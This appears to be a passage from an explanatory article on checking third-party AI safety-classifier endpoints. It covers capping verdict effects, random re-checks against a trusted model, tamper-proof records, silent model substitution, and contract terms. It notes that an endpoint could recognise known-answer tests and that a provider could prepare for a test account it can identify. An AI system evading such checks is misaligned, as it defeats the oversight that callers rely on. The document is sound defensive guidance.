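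Rules should limit the effect of UNSAFE verdicts too. A messaging service could let a verdict hide a message but require a person to approve an account closure. Emergencies may still call for an override. He and Yu recommend restricting it to strongly authenticated people, limiting how often it can be used, and auditing each use afterwards.

### Re-checks and records

A caller can send a random sample of real requests to a trusted model and compare its verdicts with the endpoint's. An endpoint might recognise known-answer tests, but it can't tell which real requests will be re-checked if the caller draws the sample after receiving the endpoint's verdicts.

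Suppose the messaging service re-checks 1% of its traffic, or 10,000 messages a day, and the two models normally disagree on 2% of them. The service would expect about 200 disagreements a day, and the daily count would rarely differ from that by more than 30 by chance. If someone flips 0.5% of all verdicts at random, the count rises to about 250, which the service would notice within a day.

Rare harmful messages are harder to monitor this way. If the endpoint starts to miss 150 harmful messages a day instead of 50, the sample will include only about one of the extra 100. The service should therefore re-check a larger share of the messages that recipients report. An agent's operator can re-check every irreversible action before it runs, since there are usually few of them.

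Records let the caller investigate when a re-check or a complaint raises doubts. A useful record contains the full input, the version of the policy prompt, the raw reply, the parsed verdict and the action that followed. It should also include the endpoint's address, any signature or attestation, and the model name the provider returned. The caller should store these records where neither the agent nor the gateway can edit them.

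Yang's experiment shows why it is worth keeping the model name returned with each reply. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 by its general name, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the returned name was the only sign of the switch. Yang's older verdicts did not include this name, so nobody can now establish which version produced them. The name can reveal a change that the provider reports honestly, but it does not prove which model ran.

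### What customers can deploy alone

Second opinions, fixed rules, re-checks and records need no help from the provider, but many other defences do. Zhou and colleagues found that customers could deploy 20 of the 50 defences in their survey by themselves. The other 30, including all the cryptographic and hardware ones, need the provider's cooperation.

Of the 20 defences that address a dishonest or curious provider, customers can deploy only six alone. Five of those hide sensitive parts of a prompt, which protects privacy but doesn't help verify the verdict. The sixth is model equality testing. The survey omits some published tests, such as the rank-based test, which also works without the provider's help. But these tests produce statistical evidence about an endpoint as a whole, so a customer acting alone still can't prove that a particular verdict came from the right model.

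Zhou and colleagues compared their own security goals with seven groups of frameworks and laws, including the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the OWASP list of risks for LLM applications. Several address malicious model files under supply-chain security, but none requires providers to let customers check which model answered them or whether the billed token count is correct.

### What a contract can ask for

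A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for some of this in a contract. The terms need to cover everything that can change a verdict, because a promise about "the model" might cover only its weights.

| Term | What the provider should agree to |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance warning of changes to the weights, precision, hidden prompts, filters, fallback models or serving software |
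| Fixed versions | No changes to any of these under a fixed version name, and a period when the old and new versions are both available |
| Incident reports | The cause, the times and the identifiers of the affected requests |
| Attestation | Hardware evidence that covers the weights, the configuration and the connection, or at least signed replies |

The overlap between versions gives the customer time to measure error rates and set new thresholds before switching. Request identifiers let the customer recheck only the requests affected by a fault, which may be a small share of traffic. If a fault affected 0.8% of the messaging service's requests, as one of Anthropic's did at first, the service could recheck 8,000 messages for each day of the fault instead of a million.

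A contract can also specify how the parties will settle a dispute about whether the model has changed. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity, the parties choose the measure of distance and the tolerance. For a safety check, they could agree on a private set of borderline messages, the number of times to send each one, and the largest acceptable shift in the share of "unsafe" answers. The contract should let the customer run this test from an account that the provider can't identify, because the provider could otherwise prepare for it.

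Such terms do not stop a provider from cheating, and a customer can enforce them only with evidence of a breach. Small customers may also have to accept standard terms, but they can still ask these questions before choosing a provider, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to give its verdicts less power.
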